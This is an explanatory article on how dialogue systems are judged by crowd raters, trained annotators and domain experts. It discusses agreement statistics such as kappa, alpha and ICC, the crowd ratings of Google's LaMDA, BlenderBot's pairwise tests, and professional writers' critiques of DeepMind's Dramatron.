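# Crowd Ratings and Expert Judgements of Dialogue Quality: What Each Measures

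## Who judges a dialogue system, and what makes a judgement reliable or valid?

A dialogue system is a computer program that converses with people in speech or text. Early ones answered the telephone and read out bus times, while current ones are mostly chatbots that run on large language models and reply to almost any message. Developers want to know whether a new version converses better than the last. Automatic measures are of limited help because many different replies to the same message can be good, so developers ask people. Some studies collect votes from paid members of the public, as Google did for its chatbot LaMDA. Others bring in professionals, as DeepMind did when it invited theatre and film writers to work with Dramatron, a program that drafts scripts. Both are called "human evaluation", but the two groups answer quite different questions.

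### One reply, four judges

In an invented exchange, a user tells a chatbot that they have slept three hours a night for two weeks and feel fantastic. The chatbot replies that this is great, that some people just need less sleep, and that the user should enjoy the extra energy and start that big project.

A crowd rater rates replies through an online platform, for pay or as a volunteer, and needs no training in the subject. The rater reads the exchange and answers short, fixed questions, such as whether the reply makes sense and how engaging it is from 1 to 5. A score on a short ordered scale like this is called a Likert rating. In some studies, raters instead see two replies and choose the better one, which is called a pairwise choice. The chatbot probably does well with crowd raters because its reply is friendly and on topic.

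A trained annotator is skilled in rating or in dialogue systems, but not in the subject of the conversation. Working from detailed guidelines, the annotator might check whether the reply contradicts anything earlier in the conversation, or estimate how satisfied the user is so far. This annotator would probably pass the reply too.

For a conversation about sleep and mood, a domain expert could be a psychiatrist. Sleeping little without feeling tired, while in high spirits, is a familiar warning sign of mania, and a psychiatrist scoring the risk of harm would probably mark the reply down heavily. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) put such questions to three psychiatrists, who rated eight factors, including the severity and likelihood of harm, on 5-point scales with written descriptions. The researchers then interviewed them about their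 reasoning.

A professional user is a domain expert who works with the system's output. For example, a nurse on a mental-health helpline who uses a chatbot to draft messages has to decide whether to send each draft and how much of it to rewrite first. In *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*, a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam (2022) distinguish judging a text by itself from measuring how it affects people who have a task to do. They consider it more valuable to know how useful a text is, but find that academic papers mostly report judgements of the text by itself.

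The user who slept three hours could also judge the conversation. That would be a participant rating, as opposed to an outside rating by someone who only read or heard the conversation. Participants know what they wanted and how the reply felt. Outside raters have to guess at both, but they can reread the exchange without being caught up in it. In this case, the user may well be delighted with the reply, which is part of the problem.

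Cost often determines whether callers or later listeners rate a dialogue. In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) worked with calls to a bus information line and wanted a rating after every exchange. Rating each turn during the call makes it longer and more expensive, and most callers only want to know when the bus leaves. People who listen to recordings later can rate every turn at their own pace.

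Crowd raters can be participants too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes Chatbot Arena, a public website that compares language models. Visitors write their own prompt, see answers from two unnamed models side by side, and vote for either answer, a tie, or both being bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

### Who counts as an "expert"

Few papers use the labels above. Papers more often compare "experts" with "users", "crowdworkers" or "non-experts", and they have used "expert" for very different kinds of people.

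Ultes and colleagues used advanced students of computer science and engineering as experts, who listened to the recorded calls and tried to rate them from the caller's point of view. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which introduced the site's ranking method, checked visitors' votes against those of "experts" who were graduate students at Berkeley. The researchers asked them to fact-check each answer with outside sources such as a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. An earlier paper on the same site, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), recruited 58 labellers and called them "expert-level" because most were graduate students. In Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, the specialists are three chatbot developers. All these people are closer to trained annotators than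 to domain experts. Psychiatrists who rate mental-health replies are domain experts, and playwrights who try out a script-writing program are professional users.

Similar people can be labelled experts in one study and non-experts in another. *BAP v2* (2025), a study of instructions given in Minecraft conversations, classes ten computer science students as "non-experts", although they had elaborate training for the task; the "expert" is one of the paper's authors. In machine translation, a 2009 study called developers of translation software "experts", but *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) reclassifies them as non-expert translators.

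Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 machine-learning publications with phrases such as "domain expert" or "non-expert" in their titles. Fifty-one gave no explicit criterion for who qualified. In one of those, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. For 29 papers, the reviewers could not work out any definition. They searched only titles, so the sample leans towards papers in which expertise was a central theme, and those are probably more careful than average.

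A finding that experts disagree with the crowd is therefore hard to interpret. Most people will attribute the disagreement to subject knowledge, and a study can be designed to isolate that. *MSciNLI* (2024), which concerns how pairs of sentences from scientific papers relate to each other, hired both its "experts" and its "non-experts" through one crowdsourcing platform, trained them in the same way and paid both $0.60 per sample, so the groups differed only in their background in the relevant sciences. In the comparisons by Ultes and colleagues and at Chatbot Arena, the groups also differed in how they encountered the dialogue. The engineering students in the first study listened to a recording of a call that the callers had taken part in. At Chatbot Arena, the Berkeley students judged responses to somebody else's prompt, with a search engine and several minutes to do so.

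Finch and colleagues isolated the effect of the rater's position, as participant or outside reader. They had 46 students converse with chatbots for 30 turns and then rate their own conversations, while eight other students from the same university rated transcripts under the same instructions. But their groups differ in size, with 32 crowd raters and three developers, and in a group of three each person's habits strongly affect the results. The sizes differ because specialists are scarce and, despite repeated recruitment attempts, few students were interested in only reading and rating.

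The form of the answer also limits what a judge can report. A psychiatrist asked only to rate engagement from 1 to 5 cannot report possible mania. An interview allows this, but interviews cannot be averaged into a score that ranks two systems. Judges also differ in what they stand to gain or lose. A crowd rater in the study by Finch and colleagues earned 60 cents for rating a conversation and lost nothing if the chatbot was bad, whereas the helpline nurse is responsible for the message. The three communication scholars who served as experts in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) knew the subject and, as co-authors of the paper, had an interest in the outcome.

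### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement is across raters or occasions. Much of this vocabulary developed in medicine, where *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* also describes reliability as freedom from error. Validity is how well a measurement captures what people take it to measure.

A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Two people who count the words in a chatbot's reply will get the same number today and next week, so the count is almost perfectly reliable, but it is a nearly worthless measure of whether the reply helped anyone.

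Whether a rating is valid depends on the claim it is used to support. Suppose five crowd raters all call a chatbot's reply about sleep sensible and warm. Their judgement is reliable because they agree, and it may also be a valid measure of how pleasant the reply is to read. It is not valid when a developer cites it as evidence that the chatbot is safe for people in a mental-health crisis.

Checking validity requires knowing what the raters were supposed to judge, and many papers do not specify this. Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count of 478 quality questions from papers on text generation. More than half lacked a definition of the quality being judged, 65% lacked the exact wording shown to raters, and a fifth did not name the quality. The papers used the word "fluency" for 15 different criteria.

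Low reliability usually weakens a claim to validity, since scores that depend on who happened to be rating cannot closely follow the quality of the replies. But raters can disagree because they are careless, because a question is vague, or because it has several defensible answers, and Gehrmann and colleagues warn against treating every disagreement as a rater's error. Because its three scholars sometimes had reasonable disagreements, the study of empathic communication concludes that researchers should ask whether a crowd or a model agrees with the experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, rather than use expert ratings as an answer key.

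### How researchers measure agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is less informative when one label dominates. If nearly all replies are good, two raters who choose "good" almost every time will agree on almost every item, whether or not they read the replies.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook-style survey, gives the standard formula:

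κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement. The expected agreement, pₑ, is how often the raters would match if each kept their own proportions of "good" and "bad" but assigned the labels independently. It equals the product of the two raters' shares for each label, summed over both labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative below that.

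Suppose two raters judge the same 100 replies, and each calls 90 of them good. Both call the same 82 replies good and the same 2 bad.

| | Rater B: good | Rater B: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: good** | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| **Rater A: bad** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 84 of the 100 replies, so pₒ is 0.84. Each rater called 90% of the replies good, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Kappa is 0.02 / 0.18, or about 0.11, which is below the 0.6 that the *Hitchhiker's Guide* gives as the usual threshold for acceptable agreement. If each rater had called half the replies good, and they had still agreed on 84, with 42 matches on "good" and 42 on "bad", chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.68.

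Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and it occurs regularly. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which rated machine summaries of court rulings, reports a kappa of −0.11 on one quality, although the raters gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was exactly zero wherever one annotator chose the same label throughout, because observed and expected agreement are then equal.

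*Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) describes a dispute over whether this is a fault in kappa. The statistician Kilem Gwet objects that the formula estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, as if raters had assigned every one at random. Kraemer and colleagues answer that high reliability is hard to reach with any measure when the items hardly differ. Gwet's coefficient, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.80 for the hundred replies above, compared with 0.11 for kappa.

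The table suggests choosing an agreement statistic according to what the ratings are for. At least one rater called 18 of the replies bad, but both raters called only 2 of those 18 bad. The 84% agreement is decent evidence if the purpose is to confirm that most replies are fine, but the low kappa is a fair warning if the purpose is to catch the bad ones, because the raters rarely agreed on which those were. *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports percentage agreement, kappa and AC1 side by side, so readers can see which situation they are in.

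Unweighted kappa penalises two raters who give a 4 and a 5 as much as two who give a 1 and a 5. For Likert ratings, Ultes and colleagues use a weighted version that penalises each disagreement by its size, so a one-point gap on a 5-point scale counts as a quarter of the maximum disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha compares how far apart ratings of the same item are with how far apart two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool would be. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the first to the second. Among the 200 ratings in the table, two random draws would differ about 18% of the time. The raters differed on 16% of replies, so alpha is about 0.12. Alpha can be used with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can take the size of a disagreement into account. Jafari and colleagues cite the usual cut-offs of 0.80 for good data and 0.67 as the minimum for drawing conclusions.

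Alpha also falls when scores barely vary. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far chatbots had come in recognising a user's delusions, day by day. Alpha was negative for the four chatbots on which the raters agreed most, because those chatbots never left the lowest stage and their scores hardly changed. A negative alpha can also come from real disagreement, as it did among the psychiatrists, and readers can tell the two cases apart only by looking at the ratings themselves.

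The intraclass correlation (ICC) divides the variation in scores by source. Jafari and colleagues interpret an ICC of 0.27 to mean that about 27% of the variance reflects real differences between replies, while the rest comes from disagreement between raters and from error. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies* counts ten versions of the ICC formula and warns that the choice strongly affects the result. None of the studies it reviewed stated which version they had used.

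Whether a strict rater and a lenient rater count as agreeing depends on the statistic chosen. If one person scores four replies 1, 2, 3, 4 and another scores them 2, 3, 4, 5, they never give the same score, but they rank the replies identically. An ordinary correlation and a "consistency" ICC are then both perfect, while an "absolute agreement" ICC is lower. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both ICCs, because a gap between them shows that some raters are systematically harsher. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) also reports ranking, calibration and leniency separately when it compares model judges (language models that rate other models' replies) with human experts.

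Whether raters' harshness matters depends on how the ratings will be used. Finch and colleagues imagine one group of raters that gives two chatbots 3.0 and 3.5, and another that gives them 4.0 and 4.5. The groups have poor item-level agreement, meaning agreement on individual replies or conversations, but complete system-level agreement, meaning agreement on which chatbot is better once the ratings are averaged. A developer who only has to pick the better chatbot can ignore the difference in harshness, but it matters to a developer who will release only a chatbot that scores above 4.

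The labels for ICC values also vary between guidelines. An ICC of 0.45 is "fair" under the guideline that Jafari and colleagues follow, but "poor" under the one in the stroke review.

The other choice is between the reliability of a single rater and that of an average. In the delusions study, a single rater's scores for the stage of recognition had an ICC of 0.82, and the average of four raters reached 0.95. For a quality that was harder to rate, the figures were 0.51 and 0.81. If a single rater's reliability is r, the average of k raters has a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With a single-rater reliability of only 0.20, the average of five raters reaches about 0.56 and the average of twenty reaches 0.83.

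That arithmetic is the statistical case for crowds, since many inconsistent judgements can produce a stable average. But a high ICC in a paper may refer to the reliability of that average, while any single rater remains unreliable. Averaging also removes only the errors that differ from rater to rater. If all twenty raters miss the sign of mania in the reply about sleep, their average will be stable and high, and it won't reflect the danger.

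## How did LaMDA measure quality with crowd raters, and why?

LaMDA was a family of language models that Google built for open-ended conversation and presented in January 2022. It is a clear example of crowd rating because nearly all its scores come from crowd votes and its developers published the raters' instructions, which many papers leave out.

### Three questions in a fixed order

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, showed crowd raters a short conversation between "A" and "B" and asked up to three questions about B's last reply.

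Raters first decided whether the reply was sensible, meaning it made sense in context and did not contradict anything B had said before. Their instructions were to use common sense and reject any reply that was confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

Raters next judged specificity. If A says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" fails because it would fit many other conversations, while "Me too. I love Eurovision songs" passes.

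For the last question, raters judged whether the reply was interesting, meaning that it was likely to catch someone's attention or arouse curiosity, or that it was unexpected, witty or insightful. In the paper's example, a user asks how to throw a ball. The advice to pick up the ball and then throw it is sensible and specific, but an answer that describes the grip, the swing of the arm and the moment of release is more satisfying.

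SSI is the average of the percentages of replies that pass each question. The first two questions come from Meena, an earlier Google chatbot. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, averaged the percentages for those two into a score called SSA. To show why sensibleness alone was not enough, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd raters called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a language model from Microsoft. None of GenericBot's replies were specific, so its SSA was 35%, compared with 51% for DialoGPT. Thoppilan and colleagues added interestingness because better models' replies could pass both questions and still be dull.

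Raters could answer yes, no or maybe, and only a yes counted. If a rater did not call a reply sensible, the researchers skipped the questions about specificity and interestingness and recorded both as no. If the rater called it sensible but not specific, the researchers recorded interestingness as no. These rules stop a chatbot from earning credit for startling nonsense. They also give sensibleness more influence than its one-third share of SSI suggests, since a nonsensical reply gets a no on all three questions.

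The rule can also hide a good reply. Suppose two of five raters don't understand a joke. The other three rate it sensible and specific, and two of them also rate it interesting. The joke is recorded as not interesting, even though most of the raters who understood it found it interesting.

Raters judged sensibleness using only common sense, so they could miss factual errors. In one of the paper's examples, LaMDA's first draft of a reply about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne named her as an influence on Miró. But Gascoigne had no solo exhibition until the early 1970s, after Miró's main working years. The claim is specific and rather interesting, so raters who did not know the dates could easily have given it all three labels.

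### What a majority label discards

Five crowd raters judged each reply, and a reply earned a label if at least three of them said yes. Suppose that each rater, independently, has a 60% chance of calling a reply interesting. The chance that three or more do so is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

The reply gets the label 68% of the time. When it does, the data no longer show the 60/40 split, so the reply looks the same as one that all five raters liked.

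| Chance that a rater says yes | Chance that the reply gets the label |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 94% |

Majority voting pushes replies' scores towards the extremes. This helps when the question has a right answer, because the vote corrects most of the raters' occasional slips. When raters judge interestingness, the two in the minority may simply have different tastes.

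Two very different chatbots can also get the same score. If each reply from one chatbot interests 60% of raters, about 68% of its replies will earn the label. Another chatbot might interest everyone with 68% of its replies and no one with the rest. A developer would try to fix the first chatbot's divided audience and the second's uneven output in different ways.

LaMDA's final scores come from its replies to 1,477 test dialogues that Adiwardana and colleagues had compiled for Meena. Of these, 315 have one turn, 500 have two and 662 have three. Adiwardana and colleagues took the opening messages from sources such as transcripts of the Loebner Prize, a Turing-test contest. Most of the dialogues concern hobbies, opinions, feelings and pleasantries, and they note that the set leaves out harder factual questions and basic arithmetic. No dialogue is longer than three turns, so a chatbot's score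 doesn't drop if it starts repeating itself after ten.

### Separate votes on safety and groundedness

Thoppilan and colleagues measured safety separately because a model can have a high SSI and still be unsafe. Three crowd raters checked each reply against a list of objectives that ruled out, for example, medical advice, slurs and conspiracy theories. A reply counted as safe if, for each objective, at least two of the three raters found no violation. The 1,458 test turns came from conversations in which people had tried to provoke unsafe replies.

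A two-of-three vote often misses dangers that few people recognise. If 30% of crowd raters would spot a danger, the chance that at least two of three do so is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22%, so the reply passes as safe about 78% of the time. The cheerful answer to the user who had slept three hours a night could be such a case. The objectives rule out medical advice, so a rater who knew nothing about mania could still reject that answer, but only if they considered "enjoy the extra energy" to be medical advice.

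Groundedness is the share of replies making claims about the outside world whose claims authoritative sources can support. Three raters judged each of 784 replies, and the majority decided. The instructions told them to check every factual claim with a search tool, so they did not have to rely on what they knew. In the training data, the team treated a claim as common knowledge and did not look it up if three raters all said they knew it to be true, so a popular misconception could pass.

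### How the votes trained the model

To collect training data, crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA, each 14 to 30 turns long, and other crowd workers voted on the replies. The paper gives the total as 121,000 turns in one place and 61,000 in another. The smaller figure works out to fewer than ten turns per conversation, which is below the stated minimum, so it probably counts only LaMDA's turns.

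The researchers then trained LaMDA to predict the votes. Before answering a user, the model wrote several candidate replies and estimated how crowd raters would label each one. The system threw out candidates whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where P is the predicted probability of each label. The user saw the candidate with the highest total. Sensibleness has triple weight here, although SSI weights the three qualities equally, because the researchers found that this worked well for all the metrics.

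With some invented probabilities, suppose a user mentions Eurovision and three candidates survive the safety filter.

| Candidate | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 3.06 |
| A remark about a favourite entry | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 3.95 |
| A clever but confusing joke | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 2.60 |

The remark about a favourite entry wins. The bland reply beats the joke, because the triple weight makes confusion expensive.

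The researchers also used the predicted votes to choose training data for LaMDA. They scored 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue with the same predictors, kept the best 800,000, and trained the model to write replies like those.

LaMDA's developers therefore trained it to do well on the same three questions they used to test it. The test votes were new, so a higher SSI is evidence that the training achieved its aim, but it is much weaker evidence about qualities that the three questions leave out. A later section covers what can happen to those qualities when a system is optimised for approval.

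### Scores and role tests

The table gives the paper's results for the smallest and largest models, before and after training on crowd data. Size is in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The SSI column averages the three scores before it, and all scores are percentages.

| Model | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | SSI | Safe | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, 2 billion | 76.6 | 46.5 | 10.8 | 44.6 | 84.8 | 45.0 |
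| LaMDA, 2 billion | 81.8 | 74.8 | 23.4 | 60.0 | 93.8 | 53.0 |
| Untuned, 137 billion | 80.2 | 49.8 | 15.8 | 48.6 | 88.0 | 57.9 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 92.3 | 79.0 | 25.7 | 65.7 | 95.2 | 73.2 |

The small model fine-tuned on crowd data beat an untuned model almost 70 times its size on safety and on SSI (sensibleness, specificity and interestingness), though not on groundedness. This gave developers a strong reason to collect crowd ratings. Most of the gain in SSI came from specificity. A majority of raters found even the best model's responses interesting only about a quarter of the time.

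Thoppilan and colleagues also tested LaMDA in two roles, as Mount Everest teaching facts about itself and as a music recommender. Crowd workers chatted with LaMDA and with the untuned model in each role, for 600 turns in total. Three other crowd workers then labelled whether each reply was helpful and whether it was in character. They marked a reply unhelpful if it contained a broken link or information that known sources could not back up.

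When playing Mount Everest, LaMDA gave helpful replies 65% of the time, compared with 18% for the untuned model. In the music role, the figures were 57% and 31%. The two models were much closer on staying in character, with LaMDA scoring 91% against 85% as Everest and 89% against 84% in the music role. When a user asked the untuned model, playing Everest, how tall it was, it replied rudely and didn't give its height.

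These differences in helpfulness are large, but the ratings measure only whether replies looked useful to people who checked the facts. The paper defines a helpful reply as one that is correct and that the user finds useful, but outside raters who had not asked the questions assigned the labels. The Everest role was an experiment in education, but no teacher judged the explanations, and nobody tested whether anyone had learned from them.

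### Why ask a crowd?

Thoppilan and colleagues do not argue at length for crowds over experts. Their choice makes sense in light of the alternatives they had.

Automatic scoring worked badly for open conversation, although it would have been the cheapest option. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference reply. In an example from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), someone suggests going to see a film. The reference reply is a refusal that proposes something active instead. A model's reply, which agrees and mentions a new film about Turing, is reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0. The paper also compared several such measures with human ratings. The best rank correlation was 0.36 on Twitter conversations, and no measure's correlation was reliably different from zero on technical conversations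 about the Ubuntu operating system. When the human judges were randomly split into two groups, the groups' ratings correlated at about 0.95 on both sets.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, worked better for Meena. Across versions of Meena, it accounted for 93% of the variation in SSA. But changing how Meena selected replies and adding a rule against repetition then raised its SSA from 72% to 79%. The underlying model and its perplexity stayed the same, so only the human votes could measure the improvement. Safety was a further problem because text from the internet contains both safe and unsafe replies, and a model can get better at predicting both. Without fine-tuning, LaMDA's safety score rose only from 84.8% to 88.0% between the smallest and largest models.

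LaMDA needed many human raters. Five votes on each of 61,000 replies come to 305,000 judgements of sensibleness alone. These would take more than 15,000 hours at three minutes each, the fastest pace of the Berkeley students who fact-checked answers for Chatbot Arena. Crowd raters with a page of instructions can answer simple questions much faster, but Thoppilan and colleagues still call the process expensive, time-consuming and complex.

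Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) note in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that experts are also harder to recruit, which makes it difficult for other laboratories to repeat a study. Their "experts" are trained annotators, such as researchers at one institution. These annotators agree more with one another, so comparing two systems may require fewer of them. This helps less with training a vote predictor, which needs many labelled examples whoever supplies the labels.

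Google also wanted a product for everyone. In February 2023, Pichai (2023) announced Bard, a conversational service that ran on LaMDA and would soon open to the public, in *An important next step on our AI journey*. No profession has special authority to judge whether a remark about Eurovision is interesting, and for small talk, ordinary people's reactions are arguably what should be measured. But Smith and colleagues point out that paid crowd workers are not necessarily the target audience either. Paid workers may behave differently from people who chat because they want to.

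Finally, Google had designed the questions for crowd workers. After several pilot rounds, Adiwardana and colleagues chose the two questions because crowd workers understood them easily, extra questions added no information, and more subjective ones lowered agreement. Two raters agreed on sensibleness 76% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, and on specificity 66% of the time, with an alpha of 0.30. Both alphas are far below the usual minimum of 0.67. The averages were much steadier than individual ratings, and SSA had a standard deviation of only 2 percentage points across seven repeated evaluations of one model.

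Those figures support using the votes to compare chatbots, but they give less reason to trust the label on any single reply. LaMDA learned from those individual labels. A large training set averages out random errors but not errors that raters share.

Answers to simple questions can also fail to measure a chatbot's strengths. XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot from Microsoft built for long-term engagement, had an SSA of only 31%, although the volunteers who talked to it reported empathy and personality. The test was not entirely fair, because most of the volunteers shared one account and the public version was limited. Still, a chatbot gets no credit for empathy under either of Meena's questions, and gets it under LaMDA's third question only if the empathy is also surprising or insightful.

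### BlenderBot and the pairwise alternative

Facebook released BlenderBot, a rival to Meena, in April 2020 and evaluated it differently, using the method from *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019). A crowd rater sees two complete conversations side by side and chooses the better speaker. Raters do not give scores, so it does not matter that some would score more generously than others. Because they see whole conversations, they can also notice when a chatbot repeats itself.

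Li and colleagues chose the wording of their questions by experiment. For each question, they had about 20 raters compare the same pair of conversations, one with a human speaker and one with a weak chatbot, and kept the wordings that produced the most agreement. For interestingness, agreement ranged from 69.6% to 86.7% depending on the phrasing. They also screened raters with a similar comparison, discarding the work of anyone who preferred the weak chatbot. As they acknowledge, high agreement does not guarantee that raters understood a question as intended. The pair was also easy to tell apart, so a wording that works there may work less well for two good chatbots that are harder to distinguish.

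According to *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), raters preferred BlenderBot to Meena 75% of the time when asked "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" They chose BlenderBot as the more human-sounding speaker 65% of the time. A smaller repeat of the comparison in *LEGOEval* (2021), with 114 judgements, found 72% for the first question and 68% for the second.

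Much of this victory came from longer replies. Without a minimum length, the same BlenderBot model averaged 9.5 tokens (words or pieces of words) per reply and tied with Meena, 50 to 50. With a minimum of 20 tokens, it averaged 21.3 and won 75 to 25. Longer replies may be more engaging, and people talking to each other averaged 18 tokens. But the minimum added no knowledge or understanding to the model, and a preference alone doesn't show why raters chose one model over the other. LaMDA's separate questions are better for diagnosis because a developer can see which score changed.

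Raters chose BlenderBot over human speakers 49% of the time, nearly a tie. Its developers still believed they were far from solving open conversation, and they described problems the test had missed. BlenderBot used the phrase "Do you have" 110 times in 100 conversations, compared with 6 times in the same amount of human conversation. A rater who sees one short conversation with each speaker cannot notice this repetition. The developers could easily provoke factual errors themselves, but few appeared in the crowd workers' chats, which began with "Hi!" and stayed on shallow topics.

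Pairwise choices also don't measure absolute quality, because the better of two chatbots may still be bad. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) notes that they require two rounds of work, since people must first hold the conversations and others must then compare them. Researchers can save some of this work by reusing the conversations in later comparisons.

Smith and colleagues compared five crowd methods and found that none was best in every case. Comparing whole conversations in pairs worked best when differences between models showed only over several turns, as with reply length. Rating one model at a time worked well when the models were similar except for small differences in quality, for instance because one had more parameters. LaMDA's raters also judged one model at a time, and one of the main uses of their ratings was to compare different sizes of the same model.

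### The developers' own reservations

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they made only limited efforts to compare crowd ratings with expert labels, which they attribute to the complexity of capturing subjective judgements. The clearest exception is safety, for which four specialists in fairness, user experience and machine learning labelled 100 conversations as a reference for checking the crowd's ratings. The paper describes no similar reference set for SSI, so a high SSI score could mean that the raters all missed the same problems.

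The LaMDA researchers did not study patterns of disagreement among raters. The paper gives no agreement figures for interestingness, the most subjective of the three questions, although Meena's developers had avoided subjective questions because raters agreed less on them. If younger raters liked a kind of joke that older raters found silly, the majority label would hide that difference. The researchers suggest that future work account for systematic disagreements that stem from social and cultural norms.

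The raters may not have resembled LaMDA's eventual users, and the paper lists the over-representation of people aged 25 to 34 as a limitation. Among the volunteers who held the safety conversations and reported their age, 56% were 25 to 34 and none were 65 or older. Among the 116 people who voted on safety, 34% were 25 to 34 and 4% were 65 or older. The published tables cover only these two groups, so the ages of the people who voted on SSI are unknown.

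LaMDA's replies scored higher than human ones on interestingness and came close on several other measures, but the researchers acknowledge that the human baseline may be weak. Crowd workers wrote the human replies, and the researchers asked them to be interesting but didn't train them extensively or reward them for good writing. Google's blog post on the project, *LaMDA*, by Cheng and Thoppilan (2022), mentions that human raters wrote these replies, but it describes the gap to "human levels" of quality without noting that the baseline may be weak.

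BlenderBot's developers had measured how much its results depended on which human conversations it was compared with. It won 49% of the time against conversations between Google employees, which were often rich and engaging. It won 56% of the time against conversations between crowd workers who had no connection to each other, although that lead was not statistically significant.

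## What do professionals judge when they work with the output?

Professional users have to work with the output they judge, unlike the raters who voted on LaMDA's and BlenderBot's replies. A playwright who keeps a weak line has to rewrite it or find an actor who can make it work, and then hear it in front of an audience. One detailed study of this kind of judgement is about Dramatron, DeepMind's script-writing program.

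Dramatron writes dialogue between fictional characters, and the writer steers it through text boxes instead of talking to it. Writers who tried it found faults that rating scales for single replies do not cover.

### From a log line to a script

In *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022) wanted to generate whole scripts, which can run to tens of thousands of words. The leading language models of the time could process at most 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, at once, so a model that kept writing would soon lose access to the script's opening scene.

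Dramatron avoids this by generating the script from the top down. The writer supplies a log line, a summary of the central conflict in a sentence or two. Dramatron uses it to generate a title and a list of characters, and then a plot, which is a list of scenes with a location and a short summary for each. It then generates descriptions of the locations and finally the dialogue, one scene at a time. At each step, the program adds the relevant earlier results to the language model's prompt, along with examples based on Euripides' *Medea* or on science-fiction films. The writer can ask for another version at any point, have the model generate more text, edit the text, or go back a step.

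The model therefore has a summary of the story when it writes a scene, but not the dialogue from earlier scenes, so two characters can settle a quarrel in one scene and start it again in the next.

### Why the researchers did not ask a crowd

Mirowski and colleagues decided that crowd rating would not work for scripts. They cite research in which crowd workers' opinions, backgrounds and cognitive biases affected their labels, and a study by Karpinska and colleagues in which crowd workers read generated text less carefully than teachers did. Automatic measures were also unsuitable because they were not designed for texts as long as a play.

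These are good reasons to worry about crowd ratings of long texts, but no crowd workers read Dramatron's scripts, so the study does not show that crowd workers would have missed what the professionals found. Most people in a theatre audience have no training in drama either, and a play has to work for them.

A better reason to ask writers is that the researchers wanted to know what it was like to write with the program. Someone who has never written a script can tell whether a scene is boring, but not whether the draft would have saved a writer a week's work.

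### Two hours with each writer

The 15 participants had worked in theatre, film or television as writers, actors, directors or producers. Each spent about two hours writing a script with Dramatron and talking about it, and DeepMind paid them £100 an hour. The fees came to at least £3,000, enough to buy several thousand ratings at the 60 cents per conversation that Finch and colleagues paid their crowd raters. Mirowski and colleagues believed theirs was the largest expert study of co-writing until then. An earlier study they cite interviewed four novelists.

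The researchers grouped the writers' comments into themes, sent out a short survey, and measured how much the writers had changed the generated text. Audiences later saw five of the co-written scripts performed.

### What the writers noticed

Several writers complained that the characters said exactly what they meant. One found the dialogue "a bit too verbalised" and wanted more subtext, the meaning an audience picks up without anyone stating it. Two others said that a character with a noble aim would announce it. A playwright who also teaches recognised this from students' work, in which characters come on stage and immediately say what they want.

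Characters can state their aims and still lack motives. One participant said that an actor starts by looking for what a character needs and wants, and would struggle to find it in these scripts. Another missed the emotional background that would explain why people act as they do, even if it never appeared in the script.

Some faults only matter in production. The teaching playwright noted that Dramatron didn't account for what a theatre can put on stage, and gave a cat as an example. A line about a cat can make sense in the script and still be difficult to stage at every performance.

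Other faults appear only when someone looks at the whole cast. In one script, both protagonists were men and all the supporting characters were women. Another writer said that the female lead existed mainly through her relationships to other people, and the teaching playwright described a woman who was always upset and, unlike the men, wanted nothing. Each of her lines might pass a check for offensive language, because the stereotype lies in which characters have goals. A rater who sees one reply at a time cannot see that pattern.

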